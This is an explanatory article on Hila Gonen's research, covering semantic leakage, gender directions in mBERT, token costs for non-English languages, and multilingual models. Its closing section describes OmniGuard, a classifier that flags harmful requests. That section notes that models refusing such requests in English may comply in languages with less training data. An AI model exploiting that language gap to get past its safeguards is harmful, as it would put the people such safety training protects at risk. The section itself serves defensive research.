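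They measured leakage with pairs of prompts. The control prompt is "His favorite food is", and the test prompt adds the sentence about koalas. A program then gives each pair a score of 1 if the answer to the test prompt is closer in meaning to the word "koalas", 0 if the control answer is closer, and 0.5 if they are equally close. The average score, as a percentage, is the Leak-Rate. If the test answer is closer in 70 pairs out of 100 and the two tie in 10, the Leak-Rate is 75%. With no leakage it would be 50%, since each answer would be closer about equally often.

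Gonen and colleagues ran 109 test prompts on 13 models from the GPT and Llama families. Every model leaked, with Leak-Rates from 61.2% to 85.5% depending on the model and on which of three programs measured similarity. Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than the same models without that training. The researchers suspect this training rewards answers that seem specific and informative. Even figures of speech leaked. After a sentence about a woman who "got cold feet", GPT-4 wrote that she hurt her ankle the next day.

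Two English speakers who didn't know the purpose of the study checked the results by judging which answer in each pair was closer to the concept. Their judgments gave the largest Llama 3 model a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, somewhat below the 71.2% to 77.3% calculated by the programs. Human judgments of GPT-4o's answers gave Leak-Rates between 70.6% and 78.4% for prompts in Hebrew, prompts in Chinese, and prompts that began in either language and ended in English. Llama 3's rate was 66.5% in Chinese, but its Hebrew was too poor to evaluate.

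The researchers chose words with strong associations, and a pair counts in full however small the difference in similarity. A Leak-Rate of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of ordinary answers contain leakage.

### Error or fair guess?

Some of these associations are reasonable. In one example, a man who has watched a flamenco concert eats paella for dinner, which is quite likely if he is in Spain. The answer "eucalyptus leaves" is clearly a mistake. GPT-4o's answer that a man who likes yellow is a school bus driver, the example in the paper's title, is also a poor guess, because few people drive school buses, whatever their favourite colour.

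Gonen and colleagues define leakage as an "undue" influence, stronger than one would expect in natural text. But the Leak-Rate only compares the answers with and without the extra sentence, so it also counts reasonable guesses. They also did not have people complete the same prompts, which would have shown how much of this behaviour is peculiar to models. They don't judge leakage as good or bad in general, because that depends on the use. When GPT-4o fills a story about a girl named Coral with seashells and dolphins, for example, it probably does no harm beyond making the story predictable.

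In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) argues that leakage can make text richer. Smilga tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest generally leaked least, but it often ignored the context. For example, whatever colour the house in the prompt was, it continued with a tree in the yard. The 3-billion-parameter model often had the highest score, mainly because it repeated words from the prompt, which the Leak-Rate counts as leakage even when the repetition makes sense.

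In October 2026, Gonen and two UBC colleagues tested whether leakage is just an exaggerated attempt to build a profile of one person. In *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026), they gave nine models prompts about two people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Every model still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same man. This doesn't settle whether the guess is fair, because a model might still assume, as a human reader would, that two neighbouring sentences are related.

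Their second experiment gives stronger evidence of error. They asked models for the likely gender of someone who had shopped at a cosmetics store, or had only walked past one. Shopping there is some evidence of a person's gender, but walking past is almost none. Yet across 124 stereotyped concepts, incidental contact shifted the answers 73% as much as direct involvement did. For concepts associated with women, incidental contact raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Tests for gender bias usually link the stereotype directly to the person, so they would not detect this effect. However, eight of the nine models were small, and the prompts were only a sentence or two long.

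Leakage could also matter for privacy. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) extends the idea to information that a model is told to hide. The model writes an unrelated creative text, and a second model guesses from that text which of two secrets the first was given.

### Consistency and abstention

Gonen's plans for her UBC group include making models more consistent and more likely to abstain from answering. She told UBC Computer Science in 2025 that getting different answers to the same question "hurts our trust in these models", and she considers reliability crucial for medical uses.

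Some evidence suggests that models already have a signal they could use to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's confidence in its answer was a much better predictor of whether it would abstain than the question's difficulty was. An increase of 0.1 in confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Gonen's two aims may therefore depend on each other, because if rewording a question changes a model's confidence, the model could answer one version and decline the other.

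## Language models across many languages

A multilingual language model learns from text in many languages. Most languages have far less text online than English, so their speakers depend on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model uses in one language what it learned in another. Gonen led two studies of what languages share inside such a model. She also contributed to several projects to make these models cheaper and safer for people who don't write in English.

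### What languages share inside a model

Multilingual BERT (mBERT) is a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. It learned by filling in blanks, without pairs of translated sentences. In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested how much it had still learned about translation.

Gonen and her colleagues gave mBERT a sentence such as "The word 'dog' in French is:", followed by a blank, and took the word it rated most probable. Across 11 languages, the top prediction was correct 44.9% of the time, and the correct word was among the top ten 70.3% of the time. Choosing the words whose vectors were closest to the English word's gave only 3.6% and 24.4%. Three of the seven phrasings they tried failed completely, including "How do you say 'dog' in French?" The test covered only words that mBERT keeps as a single token, which left 452 word pairs for Spanish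 but 42 for Korean.

Gonen and colleagues then looked at how the model stores this knowledge. Their hypothesis was that each vector is the sum of two parts, one for the language and one for the meaning:

$$\vec{v} = \vec{v}_{lang} + \vec{v}_{lex}$$

They found the language part with INLP, the method of repeated deletion from the work on gender, but trained its classifiers to recognise 15 languages instead of two genders. The directions these classifiers used make up the language part, and the rest of the vector is the shared part.

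The split worked well. When the researchers clustered vectors from the model's last layer, the clusters matched the languages with a score of 80.5%. The score rose to 90.35% when they kept only the language part and fell to 11.4% when they deleted it. Deleting it also reduced the share of English words among the model's top ten predictions for words in English sentences, from 78.3% to 41.4%. The predictions stayed almost as close in meaning to the original word. For "mother", the new ones included the Russian and Greek words for mother.

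This suggests a way to translate by arithmetic. Averaging many vectors from one language cancels out the individual meanings and leaves a vector $\vec{m}$ for the language itself. To get from English to French, subtract one average and add the other:

$$\vec{v}_{French} \approx \vec{v}_{English} - \vec{m}_{English} + \vec{m}_{French}$$

The first guess was right 10.5% of the time, and the right word was in the top ten 46.3% of the time. That is far better than looking up neighbours but much worse than asking, so most of what mBERT knows about translation seems to be in a form that simple addition can't reach. (The paper also reports that nouns were easier than verbs. It attributes those figures to the asking method, but they are too low for it and fit the arithmetic method, so the label is probably wrong.)

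### Why gender is easier to detect than to remove

In their 2022 paper, Gonen and colleagues used mBERT to study how far languages share the concept of gender. They collected short online biographies in English, French and Spanish, which were not translations of each other, and trained linear classifiers to predict each person's gender from mBERT's vectors. They then removed gender information from the vectors with INLP and trained new classifiers to check whether any remained. The table shows the accuracy in percent.

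| Biographies | Always guessing the more common gender | Classifier from the same language | Classifier from another language | After removal with the same language | After removal with another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.7 | 99.3 | 97.3–98.1 | 53.7 | 97.6–98.1 |
| French | 71.5 | 97.5 | 94.6–96.0 | 71.4 | 94.9–95.1 |
| Spanish | 72.6 | 86.0 | 84.0–84.1 | 72.5 | 82.6–82.8 |

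A classifier trained on French biographies can predict gender from English ones almost perfectly. But removing all the information that French classifiers use to predict gender hardly affects gender prediction in English.

The two results are consistent because each language has many gender directions and shares only some of them with other languages. Suppose English expresses gender in directions A and B, and French in A and C. A classifier trained on English relies mostly on A, and that one shared direction is enough for it to work in French too. Deleting A and B removes gender from English, but a new classifier can still find it in French by using C. Removing gender this way works across languages only if they share all their gender directions.

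Gonen and colleagues checked this by comparing the directions that INLP found in each language over 100 rounds. The first English and French directions had a cosine similarity of 0.777, the second pair 0.597 and the third 0.453, but the average over all pairs was only 0.037. The two languages therefore share the directions that predict gender best, while the weaker directions are specific to each language.

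This makes it less likely that debiasing a model with plentiful English data will bring the same benefit in a language with little data. However, the study covered only three European languages and one small model, and languages further from English may share even less.

Today's models transfer much more than single words and concepts between languages, but they still do better in some languages than in others. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) gave open models the same school mathematics problems in 15 languages, varying the names and numbers so that memorised answers wouldn't help. They estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

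The amount of web text in a language mattered most among the language factors. An increase of one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, while the same increase in grammatical distance from English cut the odds by about a fifth. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap between languages with much text and those with little, but did little or nothing to reduce the effect of grammatical distance. Scarce text affected final answers more than twice as much as it affected picking out the right numbers at the start, so the models' difficulty goes beyond understanding the question.

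### Paying by the token

Speakers of some languages also pay more to use a model. Suppose a sentence takes 10 tokens in one language and 30 in another, and a company charges $2 per million tokens in both. Processing a million such sentences costs $20 in the first language and $60 in the second. A model that can take in 3,000 tokens at once has room for 300 sentences in the first language but only 100 in the second. Models write one token at a time, so the same answer takes three times as long in the second language.

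Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, measured this difference for users of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Gonen was the third of seven authors. Because OpenAI charged a flat rate per token, the researchers could express each language's cost as a multiple of the English cost. Among the 22 languages they studied, most Indian languages with their own scripts cost nearly five times as much as English.

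The cause is partly technical. A typical tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merges the sequences that occur most often in its training text. A Telugu letter takes three bytes to an English letter's one, and fewer Telugu sequences get merged because Telugu is rarer in the training text. Balancing the text would help but not solve the problem, since some scripts still needed more tokens than others when Ahia and colleagues trained tokenisers on the same content in every script.

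Long token sequences can also make answers worse. GPT-3.5 could handle 4,096 tokens at once, and adding worked examples to the prompt generally improved its results. In a news summarisation test, most of the Telugu and Amharic articles took up so many tokens that there was no room for even one example.

Ahia and colleagues describe a "doubled unfairness", in which people in less developed countries pay more for poorer results. On all three tasks they analysed, costs were higher for languages of countries that score lower on the UN's Human Development Index. The evidence on quality is mixed, because GPT-3.5 checked facts better in the languages of more developed countries but did worse in them on one of the two summarisation tasks.

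Newer tokenisers have narrowed the gap a great deal. The one OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024 cuts a short greeting in Telugu from 159 tokens to 45 (*Hello GPT-4o*). Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, compared tokenisers on 2,009 translated sentences in the languages of India. The table gives the number of tokens as a multiple of the number for English. The last column is for a model from Sarvam, an Indian company that builds for these languages.

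| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Telugu | 8.32 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Median of 25 | 4.98 | 1.82 | 1.53 |

OpenAI's change cut the ratio for Odia by 60%, almost as much as for Hindi, though Odia still needs five times as many tokens as English. For Santali the ratio rose slightly. But Sarvam's figures show that neither Odia nor Santali has to take so many tokens. The three researchers work for a firm that is developing its own tokeniser, which is not included in this comparison.

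The pattern is similar elsewhere. Somide (2026) reports in *The African Language Tax* that GPT-5's tokeniser needs 1.88 times as many tokens for the median African language as for English, and 7.36 times as many for Amharic. Google's Gemma 4 needs only 2.47 times as many for Amharic as for English. Even French, which has plenty of text, needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English on the seven current tokenisers that Serval (2026) compared in *The Invisible Language Tax*, partly because the French translations were 18% longer.

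### Larger vocabularies, morphemes and experts

A tokeniser has a fixed list of tokens, its vocabulary, which all languages share. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a resulting trade-off. When languages that were doing badly were given more weight, without enlarging the vocabulary, the tokeniser beat GPT-4o's in 33 more languages but lost its lead in eight others, including Greek and Korean.

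One solution is a larger vocabulary. Liang, Gonen and colleagues (2023) built XLM-V, a model with a vocabulary of a million tokens, several times as many as GPT-4o has. They gave each language enough tokens of its own and put less emphasis on sharing tokens between languages that have few words in common. XLM-V beat XLM-R, an earlier model with a smaller vocabulary, on every task they tried. The gains were especially large for languages with little data, at 11.2 points on finding names in African languages and 5.8 points on a reasoning test in indigenous languages of the Americas.

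Limisiewicz, Blevins and colleagues, with Gonen as third author, went further in *MYTE* (2024) by changing how text is encoded as bytes. Standard encoding works character by character, which favours the Latin alphabet. MYTE assigns codes to morphemes, the smallest units of meaning, such as "un", "help" and "ful" in "unhelpful". Languages differ less in their number of morphemes than in their number of characters, so the encoded length of the same content varies less between languages. MYTE shortened the text in all 99 languages tested, most in non-European languages and non-Latin scripts. It also improved the models trained on it and reduced the differences in perplexity between languages.

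Commercial tokenisers have grown, but they still cut words in ways that match morphemes poorly. Arimbur and colleagues found that at most 35% of a tokeniser's cuts within Hindi and Marathi words fell between two morphemes.

Using fewer tokens directly saves cost and space, but whether it leads to better answers is less certain. Enevoldsen and colleagues found no meaningful difference in mathematics between models that split a language into fewer tokens and models that split it into more. This doesn't rule out an effect, because the languages that need the most tokens are mostly also the furthest from English, and the study couldn't separate the two. The improvement from XLM-V may come from more meaningful tokens as well as from shorter text.

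Languages in a multilingual model also share a limited number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so the model often does worse in a language than one trained on that language alone. To address this, Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024), with Gonen as fifth author, divided the training text into subsets, trained a separate "expert" model on each, and used the experts together. In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, they report that this method outperformed a single jointly trained model in all 16 languages tested, with the same total computing budget. Developers can also add an expert for a new language without making the model worse in the old ones.

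This only seems to conflict with the mBERT studies, which found that languages share a good deal. Sharing also does harm when a model's capacity is limited, and at this budget the harm evidently outweighed the benefit. The larger models in the mathematics study had a smaller gap between languages with much text and those with little, which would fit this explanation.

Measuring such progress requires comparable tests in many languages. Gonen has worked on such a test for named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. If annotators in two countries follow different rules about what counts as a name, a difference in scores is weak evidence about the model. Mayhew, Blevins and colleagues (2024) therefore applied one set of rules throughout *Universal NER*, a community project that began with 19 datasets in 13 languages. The second version,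 from 2026, adds 11 datasets in 10 languages. Some of these contain the same texts in several languages, which makes direct comparison easier. Gonen was one of 13 authors on the first version and one of 14 on the second.

### Detecting harmful requests in any language

Safety training mostly uses widely spoken languages, so a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with it in a language with less training data. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem using representations shared across languages. Verma led the project, and Gonen was the sixth of seven authors. The paper appeared in the EMNLP conference proceedings under the name *MULTIGUARD*.

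A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes new vectors. The first task was to find the layer where a sentence and its translation look most alike. Verma and colleagues scored each layer as follows:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(e_i, l_i) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(e_i, l_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector of an English sentence, $l_i$ is the vector of its translation, and $N$ is the number of sentences. The first term is the average similarity between translations, and the second is the average similarity between unrelated sentences. Subtracting the second is essential because unrelated sentences can also have similar vectors. If translations have a similarity of 0.95 in one layer and unrelated sentences have 0.90, the layer barely distinguishes meanings and scores 0.05. A layer with 0.80 and 0.40 is much more useful and scores 0.40. In Llama 3.3,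 a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, layer 57 of 81 had the highest score.

Without changing Llama itself, the researchers then trained a small neural network to classify prompts as harmful or harmless from that layer's vectors. They translated 2,800 English examples, but trained on only half of the study's 73 languages (53 natural and 20 artificial).

The classifier averaged 86.22% accuracy across the 53 natural languages and 73.06% across the artificial ones. The layer scores were also much lower for the artificial languages, so Llama probably represents their meaning less well. In languages left out of training, OmniGuard beat two rival filters that the team had retrained on the same languages.

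The paper reports an overall gain of 11.57% over the strongest rival for text in many languages. On six existing multilingual tests, OmniGuard led PolyGuard, a filter trained on far more examples, by only about 3 points (86.36% against 83.19%). Four of these tests seem to consist almost entirely of harmful requests, because one weak filter scored below 1% on each. A filter that flagged everything would get a near-perfect score on them. On the other two, in Thai and Ukrainian, PolyGuard was ahead by about 2 and 3 points. OmniGuard is good at catching harmful requests, but these results are weaker evidence that it avoids flagging harmless ones.

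The same approach works for images and speech, with a different model for each. To choose a layer, the researchers compared images with their captions and recordings with their transcripts, instead of using translations. Accuracy was 88.31% for images, a gain of 20.44% over the best rival, and 93.09% for audio. They knew of no existing filter for harmful audio, so they compared the audio results with those of text filters applied to each recording's transcript.

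OmniGuard is also about 120 times faster than the next fastest filter. It reuses vectors that the main model computes anyway, while most filters are separate language models that have to process the whole prompt. But it needs access to those vectors, so outsiders can't add it to a closed commercial model.

OmniGuard's success is compatible with the failure to remove gender across languages, because a detector needs only some signal that languages share and can ignore whatever is specific to each one.

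A different team's later system, also called *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), instead uses separate models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on more than 210,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. This filter identifies the rule that a request breaks and gives its reasons, which helps people check its decisions. It takes more computation than a small classifier, but it runs beside the main model, so it doesn't need that model's internal vectors.
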